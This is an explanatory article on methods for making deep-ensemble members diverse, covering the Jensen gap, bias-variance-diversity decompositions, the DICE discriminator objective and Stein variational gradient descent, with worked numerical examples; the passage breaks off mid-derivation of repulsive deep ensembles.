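# Training deep ensembles to be diverse: discriminator, Stein variational and PAC-Bayes objectives and their costs

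## Deep ensembles and how their diversity is measured

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several neural networks, called members, trained on the same task. In the standard form, the members share an architecture and a training set, and differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training data. People use deep ensembles because the averaged prediction is usually more accurate than a single member's, and because the spread among the members' predictions roughly indicates how far to trust the average.

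Both benefits vanish if the members always agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that an ensemble whose members have converged to nearly the same solution shows little spread, however wrong that solution is.

Standard practice leaves the differences between ensemble members to chance, but researchers have also tried training objectives that push the members apart. One family trains an extra network, a discriminator, to detect information that the members' internal features share. Another uses Stein variational gradient descent, an update rule with a term that repels similar networks from one another. A third minimises a PAC-Bayes bound, a statistical guarantee on the error of a weighted set of models, in a form that rewards variation among them. Judging whether these methods improve on chance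 enough to justify the extra effort requires measuring how different the members are and how much those differences help.

### Independent training

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the recipe that most users still follow. Choose a number of members M (they recommended five). Give each network its own random starting weights, and train each on the whole training set in its own shuffled order, with no communication between them. Then, for an input x, average the probabilities:

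$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

This is independent training, the baseline that every method with a diversity term has to beat. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, the classical way to make ensemble members differ, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Bagging made their results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks perform worse with less data.

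Ten years later, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for estimating uncertainty in deep learning. The main drawback is that five members need five times as much computation for training and prediction, and five times as much storage, as one.

### Why chance is enough to make networks differ

A network's training loss, as a function of its weights, has many separate low regions, or basins. The basin a training run reaches depends on its initial weights and the random order of the training data. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), varying these reliably leads ensemble members to different basins.

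In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers from different random starts. The weight vectors of two trained networks were nearly orthogonal, and the networks disagreed on a substantial share of labels. Snapshots saved during a single training run made much more similar predictions. The random start contributed more to the differences between networks than the shuffling of the training data did.

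Very little randomness is needed to make the members of an ensemble differ. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network at some point in training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. For a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training sent the copies into different basins, with a barrier of high loss on the straight line between them. The same changes had far less effect once 0.5% of the training had passed. So the variety in a deep ensemble arises almost at once, and later interventions need to be much larger to have any effect.

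Chance therefore tends to produce less diversity among networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model, because they all begin at the same point, far from a random start. However, on two of the language tasks that Kwok and colleagues tried, the start with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers.

### Scoring a prediction

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model gives the true class the highest probability. It ignores confidence, so researchers also report scores that take confidence into account. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The NLL is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when a confident mistake leaves it at 0.01. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the targets (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), averaged over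 the classes. Lower is better for both scores, and both are proper scoring rules, meaning no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a bin holds 100 predictions with an average confidence of 90% and 80 are correct, its gap is 0.10. The result depends on how one draws the bins, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, and a network can have a low ECE without making useful predictions. On a balanced ten-class problem, a network that always gives each class 10% has an ECE of zero.

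Temperature scaling reduces miscalibration with little computation. It divides a network's logits (its raw output scores) by a single number T before turning them into probabilities, with T chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less confident, and scaling doesn't change a single network's top class. Ensembles are harder to calibrate this way because averaging the members' predictions already lowers confidence. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) found that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, scaling each member separately improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. Fitting one shared temperature to the averaged prediction was safer.

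Any claim that a diversity method improves calibration needs to be tested against a temperature-scaled baseline. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the advantage of deep ensembles over rival methods shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated. The advantage of one kind of ensemble over another could easily shrink in the same way. Temperature scaling adds only one parameter and needs a little held-out data.

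### The Jensen gap

Write ℓ for the loss on one example. The loss of the ensemble equals the average loss of its members minus a remainder:

$$\ell(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ell(p_m)-\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ell(p_m)-\ell(\bar p)\right]$$

The equation is algebraically trivial, since the average loss appears twice with opposite signs. The useful part is that the bracket is never negative, which follows from Jensen's inequality. The curve of −ln p bends upwards, so its value at an average of points cannot exceed the average of its values at those points. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, average the bracket over the data to get their measure of predictive diversity, the Jensen gap.

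Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class. Their NLLs are 0.105 and 0.693, which average to 0.399. The averaged prediction assigns the true class 0.7, and its NLL is 0.357. The gap between the average NLL and the NLL of the averaged prediction is 0.043 before rounding.

The identity guarantees that the ensemble improves on its average member, but not necessarily on its best one. Here the better member, at 0.105, easily beats the ensemble. The average is still the sensible comparison because in practice nobody knows in advance which member will be better on a given input.

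Now suppose both members give the true class 0.7. The average NLL and the ensemble's NLL are both 0.357, so the gap is zero and averaging gains nothing. This ensemble still has the same loss as the pair that disagreed, because that pair's gap only offset its higher average NLL. Abe and colleagues plot the gap on one axis and the members' average loss on the other. Ensembles of equal quality lie along diagonals, and widening the gap helps only if the average loss rises by less. They found that forcing large networks to disagree usually raises the average loss by at least as much as it widens the gap.

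The gap matters in practice even for people who don't train for diversity. Most users tune settings such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) on a single network and copy them to every member, without accounting for the gap. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared this with tuning on the ensemble's own loss, which reduced the ensemble's error from 19.2% to 18.5% on a task of classifying molecular graphs. On a news-classification task, the two procedures picked the same setting. The clearest gain came from using the ensemble's performance, instead of each member's, to decide when to stop training. Members then trained for longer, past the point where their own NLL began to worsen, and the ensemble had lower error and lower NLL.

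### Bias, variance and diversity

For squared error, the gap equals the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean, as Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby proved in 1994. This quantity does not depend on the true answer, so one can compute the gap without knowing it. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the same identity to yes/no questions to explain the gains from pooling several AI forecasters.

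With NLL and averaged probabilities that convenience is lost. Take the two members from before, on a problem with two classes A and B, where they give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The size of the gap now depends on which class is true:

| Loss and way of combining | Gap if A is true | Gap if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, averaged probabilities | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| NLL, averaged probabilities | 0.043 | 0.294 |
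| NLL, normalised geometric mean | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The normalised geometric mean multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the M-th root, and rescales the results to add up to one. In this example it gives A a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.7. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that each loss in a broad family, the Bregman divergences, has one matching way of combining predictions that makes the Jensen gap independent of the label. For NLL, the match is the geometric mean. Most deep ensembles average probabilities instead, so their Jensen gap depends on which members were right as well as on how much they disagree.

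With the matching combination, Wood and colleagues proved that

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is the part of the loss that no model could remove. Bias and variance are defined over many training runs of the same kind of network, each with fresh data and a fresh random seed. Bias is the loss that comes from the typical prediction of these runs being off target, and variance is how much single runs scatter around that typical prediction. Diversity is how much the members of one ensemble scatter around their combined prediction. Wood and colleagues left open exactly which losses can be split in this way. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) has since argued that only Bregman divergences and close variants of them can.

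Wood and colleagues argue against making diversity as high as possible. Although it is the only term with a minus sign, raising it helps only while bias and variance stay fixed, which they rarely do. When all the members come from the same training procedure, diversity can never exceed the average variance, so it can at most cancel that variance and can't reduce the errors the networks share.

For squared error, if M members are independent draws from one training procedure, their expected diversity is (1 − 1/M) times the variance. Five independently trained members therefore achieve 80% of the available error reduction, and ten achieve 90%. With five members, an objective that forces disagreement can gain only the remaining 20%, unless it also changes the members themselves. That change may help, by making the members err in systematically different ways, or hurt, by making each of them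 weaker.

Adding members to an ensemble while changing nothing else keeps bias and variance constant, so all of the improvement comes from diversity. In their experiments with small networks reading handwritten digits, the squared correlation between improvement and diversity was about 0.99. It fell to 0.59 when they fixed the number of members at ten and varied the depth of the decision trees in the ensemble. In the digit experiment, networks with 20 hidden units made a more diverse ensemble than networks with 100, but the larger networks made the better one. They conclude that diversity should be managed rather than maximised, because it is part of a three-way trade-off with bias and variance. Second-order PAC-Bayes bounds, which subtract a variance term from the members' average loss, include the same trade-off.

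### Weights, outputs and features

The discussion so far concerns differences in function space (the members' outputs). Training objectives can also push members apart in weight space (their parameters) or in feature space (the values a network computes just before its final classification layer). Increasing diversity in one space doesn't necessarily increase it in another.

Comparing weights is the most misleading way to judge diversity, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x) using input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 2 and 3. Swapping the two units changes its weight vector from (1, −1, 2, 3) to (−1, 1, 3, 2) but leaves the function unchanged, so an ensemble of the two networks would gain nothing. A layer of 20 units has more than two quintillion such orderings. Kwok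 and colleagues checked whether reordering could explain why their nudged copies diverged by searching for the ordering that best aligned the two networks. The barriers remained, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a better search might still find a match.

Disagreement in outputs is easier to interpret. Two classifiers that each get 90 of 100 images right may fail on the same ten images or on twenty different ones. Averaging their predictions leaves shared mistakes in place, but it can correct a mistake that only one network makes if the other is more confident in the right answer. Fort and colleagues calculated how often two networks would disagree if their errors were unrelated. With ten classes and 90% accuracy each, they would disagree on about 19% of inputs. Independently trained networks came closer to this level than any method that drew its members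 from a single training run, but they still fell short. Diversity objectives try to close this gap.

Two networks can give the same outputs while relying on different features. One may recognise a boat by the outline of its hull and another by the water around it. On ordinary test photographs, where boats sit on water, the two agree and the Jensen gap is close to zero, but they disagree on a boat on a trailer in a car park. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of feature similarity, compares two networks' features across a set of inputs and is unaffected by the order of the units. Kwok and colleagues found that, among small image classifiers trained from scratch, pairs of copies with less similar features performed better as ensembles. They found no such trend for larger image models fine-tuned from a pretrained start, so a difference in features is at best a loose guide to how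 much an ensemble will gain.

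## Training features to be non-redundant with a discriminator

Two members of an ensemble can make the same mistake because their features encode the same irrelevant detail, such as the water behind a boat. Ramé and Cord (2021) proposed DICE, a method that trains members to reduce this overlap. It adds a discriminator, an auxiliary network that receives features from two members and estimates whether they come from the same image or from two images of the same class. If it can distinguish the two cases, the features must share information beyond the class, and the training objective penalises this shared information.

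Earlier diversity methods mostly pushed the members' predictions apart. Ramé and Cord objected that this makes each member much less accurate. They looked for diversity that preserves the class information in every member, and most of the mathematics in DICE is meant to achieve this.

### Shared information, with and without the class

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another:

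$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The fraction is how often a and b occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If A and B are independent, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|Y), is the mutual information between A and B computed within each class Y and then averaged over the classes. Ramé and Cord call it conditional redundancy when A and B are the features of two ensemble members.

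Take a set of photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, with half of each species photographed indoors. Suppose the features of both members record the species and the place. One member's features then reveal the other's completely, so the two share 2 bits. Among the dogs alone, the species is already settled and only the place is left to share, so the conditional redundancy is 1 bit. Other combinations give other totals:

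| Member 1 records | Member 2 records | Shared bits | Shared bits given the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| species and place | species and place | 2 | 1 |
| species and place | species | 1 | 0 |
| species | species | 1 | 0 |
| species | place | 0 | 0 |

An objective that drives the unconditional figure to zero must lead to a result like the last row, where member 2 can only guess the species. The conditional figure is also zero in the second and third rows, where both members still classify perfectly and only the information about place is missing, from one member or from both.

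The same condition had already appeared in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), which addresses a different problem. It describes training a small model alongside a large one so that the small one absorbs the simple shortcuts in a dataset. The two models should be independent given the label, since they can't be unconditionally independent when both predict it.

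### Compressing each member

DICE also penalises surplus information inside each single member, using an information bottleneck. This is a loss that rewards features for predicting the label and charges them for everything they retain about the input. With X for the image, Z for the features and Y for the label, the usual version minimises

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,I(X;Z)-I(Y;Z)$$

where a larger β means weaker compression. The charge I(X;Z) covers useful information as well as surplus. A member that records species and place pays for 2 bits, although one of them is the answer.

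*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) instead penalizes I(X;Z|Y), the information about the image that remains once the label is known. The ideal, called Minimum Necessary Information, is a representation that holds all of the image's information about the label and nothing more. In the example, the penalty is now 1 bit for encoding both species and place, and zero for encoding species alone.

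On paper the change is smaller than it looks. The features depend on the label only through the image, so I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z). Substituting this into the usual objective gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,I(X;Z|Y)-\Big(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)I(Y;Z)$$

which is the conditional objective with different weights. The practical difference comes from the approximation. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a deep network, so both versions use an upper bound that measures how far each image's features lie from a reference distribution. The usual bottleneck has one reference for all images, and pulling every image towards the same centre works against the classifier. The conditional bottleneck has one reference per class, with a centre that training adjusts. If both distributions are Gaussian with unit variance, the penalty is half the squared distance between an image's average features and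 the centre of its class.

The full DICE objective for M members is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\frac{1}{\beta}\,I(X;Z_i|Y)-I(Y;Z_i)\Big]+\frac{\delta}{M-1}\sum_{i<k}I(Z_i;Z_k|Y)$$

In practice, the −I(Y;Z) part becomes each member's ordinary classification loss. The last sum runs over all pairs of members, and δ is the diversity weight. Each member belongs to M − 1 pairs, so dividing by M − 1 keeps the strength of its diversity penalty steady as the ensemble grows.

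The two penalties overlap because two members can share no more surplus information than either of them holds. A perfect bottleneck would therefore bring the conditional redundancy to zero by itself, as in the third row of the table. But it would also remove evidence that helps classification, so DICE uses a weak bottleneck that lets members keep some surplus, and penalizes the surplus they share.

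### One training step

Each step begins by passing a batch of labelled images through every member. Each member produces an average feature vector for each image, and the algorithm adds random noise to it to get the sampled features. Without the noise, nearly every image would have its own distinct features, so a powerful enough discriminator could memorise which vectors belong together, regardless of what they represented.

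The algorithm then builds two kinds of pair. A same-input pair joins member 1's features of one dog photograph with member 2's features of the same photograph. A same-class pair joins member 1's features of that photograph with member 2's features of another dog. The discriminator also receives the class, and its output w is its estimated probability that the pair comes from a single image. Its training loss is the standard one for a yes/no classifier:

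$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{same input}}[\log w]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{same class}}[\log(1-w)]$$

The discriminator's output gives an estimate of the conditional redundancy. Let p be the probability of a given pair of features among same-input pairs, and q its probability among same-class pairs. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the best discriminator outputs w = p/(p + q), so w/(1 − w) = p/q. This density ratio is the ratio inside the logarithm in the formula for mutual information conditioned on the class.

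In the example where both members record species and place, the two places always match in same-input pairs of dogs, with half the pairs indoors and half outdoors. In same-class pairs of dogs, each of the four combinations of places has probability 1/4. The ratio for a matching pair is therefore (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, so the best w is 2/3 and the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is 1 bit, the conditional redundancy in the first row of the table. If member 2 stops recording the place, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution, so w is 1/2 everywhere and the estimate is zero.

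To update the members, the algorithm holds the discriminator fixed and adds this term to their loss, weighted by δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{same input}}\Big[\log\frac{w}{1-w}\Big]$$

The gradient passes back through the discriminator and the features to the members' weights, and changes the members so that their features of one dog photograph resemble features of two different dogs. The discriminator then trains on the new features, and the cycle repeats, as in generative adversarial networks, where an image generator and a discriminator train against each other. The redundancy estimate is only as good as the current discriminator. If the discriminator has not adapted to the members' latest features, or is too small to detect a complicated dependence, the penalty falls while the redundancy remains. Keeping the discriminator up to date with the members accounts for much of the extra tuning that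 DICE needs.

A simple distance between feature vectors would need no discriminator, but training can increase it without making the features differ more in content. For example, doubling every feature doubles the distance between two members but leaves the information in the features unchanged. *Model and Feature Diversity for Bayesian Neural Networks in Mutual Learning* (2024), a study of networks that train alongside one another, reports that directly maximising the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) or L2 distance (the straight-line distance) between features did not reliably help. It suggests that such a loss could push the features apart indefinitely. Mutual information, by contrast, does not change when features are rescaled or reordered.

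### The term that DICE leaves out

The penalty on the members is half of a known formula. Donsker and Varadhan showed that one can write a divergence between two distributions, and hence conditional mutual information, as a maximum over functions f:

$$I(Z_1;Z_2|Y)=\max_f\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{same input}}[f]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{same class}}[e^{f}]\Big)$$

The best f is the logarithm of the density ratio, so DICE replaces f with log[w/(1 − w)]. It then keeps the average over same-input pairs and drops the term for same-class pairs.

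With a perfect discriminator, the dropped part is zero, because the average of p/q over pairs drawn from q is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. In the dog example, half the same-class pairs match and have a ratio of 2, and the other half have a ratio of 0, so the average is 1.

The same-class term carries a minus sign, so its gradient pushes members to raise the ratio on same-class pairs, for example by making the features of two different dogs look as though they came from one photograph. Ramé and Cord conjectured that this would create false correlations between members, and their results were consistent with that. Training with only the same-class term made the ensemble less diverse than the bottleneck alone, and using both terms gave slightly lower diversity and accuracy than using only the same-input term. Dropping the same-class term also saves computation.

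The same-input part alone could not train the discriminator, because adding a constant to f raises that average without limit. In the full formula, the same-class part cancels the increase. DICE avoids this problem by training the discriminator as a classifier, which fixes the scale of w.

### Why only pairs

An ensemble's features can be redundant even when every pair of members is independent. Suppose that, within a class, member 1's feature is the result of one fair coin toss, member 2's is the result of another, and member 3's is whether the two results match. Any two of these features are independent, but together they determine the third. Conditional total correlation would detect this redundancy because it compares the joint distribution of all the members' features, given the class, with the distribution they would have if they were all independent.

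Dependence among all members at once is hard to estimate, because the discriminator would need a much longer input and the ratio it must learn becomes more extreme as members are added. Handling every subset separately also soon becomes impractical, since ten members form 45 pairs and 968 larger groups. DICE therefore sums over pairs and ignores higher-order dependence. This is partly justified for squared error, where the benefit of averaging depends only on the variances and pairwise covariances of the members' errors. No such exact rule holds for averaging probabilities under NLL, so using only pairs is an approximation in that case.

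### Accuracy on CIFAR-100

The main tests used CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, and ResNets, a standard family of image networks numbered by how many layers they have. Some ensembles consisted of separate networks, and others of branches that share their early layers but have separate later ones.

| Design | Independent objective | DICE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, four networks | 77.38% | 77.92% | 0.54 |
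| ResNet-110, three branches | 80.54% | 81.67% | 1.13 |

On the 10,000 test images, the gains amount to 54 and 113 more correct answers. The abstract of *DICE* reports that five DICE networks match seven independent ones, a comparison that matters mostly for how much compute an ensemble needs. The branches gained more, perhaps because sharing early layers leaves the members with more redundancy to remove. The two rows can't confirm this, since they also differ in depth and number of members.

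In ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method, the bottleneck without any diversity term accounted for some of the gain. Adding a penalty on unconditional redundancy helped further, and the conditional penalty did best. Despite the two-bit example, the unconditional penalty did not ruin the members, because the classification loss still preserved the class information. These differences are tenths of a percentage point, and the whole gain for four ResNet-32 networks is 0.54 points, so the case for conditioning on the class rests more on the argument for it than on the size of the effect.

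The diversity weight δ works best at an intermediate value. Above that value, the members lose accuracy faster than the ensemble gains from their differences. Conditioning on the class can't prevent this, because the conditional penalty also discourages the use of useful but incomplete evidence about the class.

Suppose a long snout is visible in 80% of the dog photographs and in none of the cat photographs, and both members record whether they detect one. The two members then share 0.72 bits among dogs and none among cats, so with equal numbers of dogs and cats the average conditional redundancy is 0.36 bits. The snout also carries 0.61 bits of information about the species. A member that dropped it would do 0.61 worse on the classification term and 0.36 times δ better on the redundancy term. Ignoring the bottleneck term, it is therefore better to keep the snout when δ is 1 but to drop it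 when δ is 2. With real images, much of the information that two good classifiers share given the class probably also comes from features that help identify the class.

### Calibration, and an outside test

After temperature scaling, DICE lowered the ensemble's NLL on CIFAR-100 from 0.810 to 0.798 but raised its ECE from 0.016 to 0.026. The DICE ensemble was also more accurate, which lowers NLL, so its lower NLL is not evidence of better calibration.

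Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, tested DICE as a competitor to a method of their own, which trains members to rely on different regions of the image. They used five ResNet-18 networks, repeated each CIFAR experiment with five random seeds, and applied temperature scaling throughout:

| | CIFAR-10, independent | CIFAR-10, DICE | CIFAR-100, independent | CIFAR-100, DICE |
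|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble accuracy | 96.07% | 95.90% | 80.95% | 81.26% |
| Average error of a member | 4.89% | 5.24% | 23.12% | 23.20% |
| NLL | 0.130 | 0.145 | 0.721 | 0.746 |
| ECE | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.038 | 0.045 |

The CIFAR-100 results support the central idea of DICE. The members' errors overlapped less than under independent training, and the average member was hardly any worse. In the same experiment, adaptive diversity promoting, which pushes predictions apart, raised the members' average error to 25.13%. But DICE improved ensemble accuracy by only 0.31 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.54 between seeds for the independent ensembles. On CIFAR-10, both the members and the ensemble became less accurate with DICE. Calibration error was higher with DICE on both datasets, as it was in the original paper.

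Dereka and colleagues could not get DICE to converge on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This suggests that someone who just wants a better ensemble would have trouble with DICE. It doesn't prove that DICE can't work at that scale, because the researchers were proposing a rival method and had less reason to spend weeks tuning an older one.

### DIBS

DIBS, a method from 2020, also uses a bottleneck, random sampling of features, and an adversarial loss that makes the members' features differ. Its somewhat different purpose is to make the members' predictions cover the possible answers when several are reasonable, such as the paths a car might take as it approaches a fork.

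The DIBS objective is closer to the unconditional versions in the DICE ablations, because its bottleneck pulls features towards one reference distribution for all classes and its adversarial loss uses pairs of sampled features without holding the class fixed. This is reasonable for the car at the fork, since two members that predict different turns may both be right. In classification with one correct label, the members should agree about the label, but an adversarial loss that ignores the class penalizes the class information they share, and the classification loss has to offset that penalty. DICE does not penalize shared class information.

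### Later work without the discriminator

Like DICE, several later papers aim to make members or components rely on different information, but most do so without a feature discriminator.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) compares five diversity terms, one of which minimises the mutual information between the predictions of any two members. With ten classes, the joint predictions of two members form a table of 100 cells, which can be estimated by averaging over a batch, so no auxiliary network is needed. The penalty applies only to synthetic images, in which a diffusion model (a type of image generator) combines features that never occur together in the training data. On real images, each member is trained with only the ordinary classification loss, so the diversity term doesn't conflict with the correct label there.

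*Enhancing the "Immunity" of Mixture-of-Experts Networks for Adversarial Defense* (2024) gives three reasons against minimising the mutual information between the high-level features of several expert networks. First, mutual information is hard to estimate accurately. Second, high-level features already carry information about the output, so restricting them could reduce accuracy. Third, the experts were meant to use different pixels, which a penalty on high-level features does not directly address. DICE addresses the second objection by conditioning on the class, but only partly addresses the first.

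The substitute is also a mutual information, between the location of an influential pixel and the expert it influenced, both of which are easy to measure. With two experts, it is zero if they rely on the same pixels and 1 bit if they rely on entirely separate regions, because the location then identifies the expert. Maximising it is approximately the same as pushing each expert's heatmap of influential pixels away from the average heatmap.

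To save computation, people often train several small classification heads on top of one frozen network. The heads share the same fixed features, so the penalty in DICE would have no effect. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) argues that such heads tend towards similar decision functions even when their weights differ, since they receive the same features, labels and loss. The paper uses a loss on the heads' outputs that encourages them to behave differently on inputs unlike the clean training data.

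A single network may also fail to learn some features because simpler ones already fit the training data, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this by removing from each gradient update the directions that dominate the network's weight matrices, which forces the network to use other features. This worked in a test with extreme simplicity bias, and it doesn't require a second ensemble member or an adversary.

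Redundancy can also be removed after training. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) starts from a pool of varied, trained models and discards redundant ones, on the grounds that training for diversity offers no rule for pruning a pool somebody else has trained. It measures redundancy with a kernel-based dependence score, which compares tables of how similar each model's outputs are for every pair of inputs. Two models are dependent if their tables match. CKA, the feature-similarity measure from the previous section, is a normalised score of the same type. Since the models are fixed, the score only has to rank them, and no gradient has to pass through it.

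## Stein variational gradient descent: repulsion between weights

Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) trains all the members of an ensemble together, and at every step it uses a formula to push each member's weights away from the weights of the others. It therefore doesn't need a second network like the one DICE trains to detect what its members share. Liu and Wang (2016) proposed it in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* as a general method of Bayesian inference. The repulsion came from their attempt to represent a probability distribution by a few points, and researchers only later used it to make ensembles diverse.

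### A few networks in place of a distribution

Ordinary training looks for one good setting of a network's weights. Bayesian inference gives every possible setting a probability. It starts with a prior p(w), the probability of the weights w before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the training labels:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(w)\prod_{k}p(y_k\mid x_k,w)$$

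The result is the posterior, and the constant Z makes its total probability one. The Bayesian prediction for a new input is the average of the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by the network's posterior probability.

Ordinary training with weight decay climbs to a peak of the posterior and stops there. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is the network's total NLL on the training data plus the negative log prior. A Gaussian prior contributes a penalty on the squared weights, which is weight decay.

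Averaging over all settings of millions of weights is infeasible, so particle methods keep only n settings, called particles, and average the predictions of those n networks. A deep ensemble predicts the same way, but independent training drives each of its networks to a peak of the posterior. To approximate the posterior well, the particles should instead spread over the whole region of high probability.

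### The update

Let q be the current distribution of the particles. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under q of log q(w) − log p(w|D), measures how far q is from the posterior and is zero only when the two match. Liu and Wang considered moving each particle a small step in a direction φ(w) that may depend on its position. Such a step reduces the KL divergence at the rate

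$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\phi(w)\cdot\nabla\log p(w\mid D)+\nabla\cdot\phi(w)\big]$$

The gradient part is larger when φ moves the particles towards more probable weights, and the divergence part, ∇·φ, is larger when φ spreads them out. If q already equals the posterior, the two parts cancel for every smooth φ, so no small move can improve the approximation. This cancellation is Stein's identity, which gives the method its name. The constant Z drops out because the gradient of log p does not depend on it.

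With no restriction on φ, the best direction would be ∇log p − ∇log q, but that requires the density q at each particle, and a handful of points has no density. Liu and Wang therefore searched only among functions built from a kernel k(w, w′), which scores how similar two particles are. Within that family the best direction has a simple formula. Replacing the average under q with an average over the n particles gives the SVGD update:

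$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j}\log p(w_j\mid D)+\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)\Big]$$

The driving term, which contains log p, moves member i uphill along a weighted average of all the members' gradients, with more weight on similar members. The repulsive term is the gradient of the kernel. With the usual Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖w − w′‖²/h), it equals (2/h)(w_i − w_j) times the kernel value, which pushes member i away from member j. The push is strongest when the two are √(h/2) apart and fades when they are much closer or much further away.

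The bandwidth h sets the range of the interaction. Each member follows only its own gradient if h is very small, but if h is very large, every kernel value is close to 1 and all the members follow the same averaged gradient with almost no repulsion. Liu and Wang used the median heuristic, h = med²/ln n, where med is the median distance between pairs of particles (here, ensemble members), and recomputed h as the particles moved. This makes the kernel equal to 1/n for two members at the median distance, so the other members together influence a member about as much as it influences itself.

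With one particle, the kernel is 1 and its gradient is zero, so SVGD reduces to ordinary training with weight decay. Liu and Wang saw this as a strength because the method should therefore still work with very few particles. D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel (2021), in *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that training n networks independently is also a special case, with a kernel that equals n when two particles are identical and 0 otherwise.

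Liu and Wang tested SVGD with 20 particles, each holding the weights of a network with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. On nine of ten regression datasets, SVGD had lower error than probabilistic back-propagation, an earlier Bayesian method designed for neural networks. Liu and Wang did not compare SVGD with 20 independently trained networks, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of repulsion from the benefit of averaging.

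### Two particles on a line

In this example, the target is a standard normal distribution, so the gradient of its log density at x is −x. The two particles are at 0.5 and 1.0, the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²), and the step size is 0.1. The kernel value for the pair is e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.779.

For the particle at 0.5, the driving term is ½(1 × (−0.5) + 0.779 × (−1.0)) = −0.639. The repulsive term is ½ × 2 × (0.5 − 1.0) × 0.779 = −0.389. They add up to −1.029, so the particle moves to 0.397.

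| Start | Driving term | Repulsive term | After SVGD | After plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.639 | −0.389 | 0.397 | 0.450 |
| 1.0 | −0.695 | +0.389 | 0.969 | 0.900 |

Both particles move towards the peak at zero, but repulsion speeds up the inner one and slows down the outer one, so the gap between them grows from 0.50 to 0.57. Plain gradient ascent shrinks it to 0.45. With the median heuristic, the bandwidth would have been 0.36 instead of 1, and the gap would have grown to 0.63.

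With more steps, plain gradient ascent takes both particles to zero, while SVGD with the same kernel leaves them at −0.63 and 0.63. The SVGD particles have a variance of 0.40, against 1 for the target, so even in this easy case two particles make the distribution look much narrower than it is.

### Keeping each member's own gradient

SVGD's driving term is awkward for neural networks because it averages gradients from members in different basins. With ten members all at the median distance from one another, the other nine supply 47% of the weight in a member's averaged gradient (0.9 of 1.9). Suppose two networks compute the same function with their two hidden units in opposite order. A change that improves unit 1 of one network belongs in unit 2 of the other, and averaging their gradients applies it to the wrong unit.

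D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, removed the averaging. Their starting point is the unrestricted direction ∇log p − ∇log q. They replaced the unknown density q with a kernel density estimate, which puts a copy of the kernel on every particle and averages the copies. The update becomes

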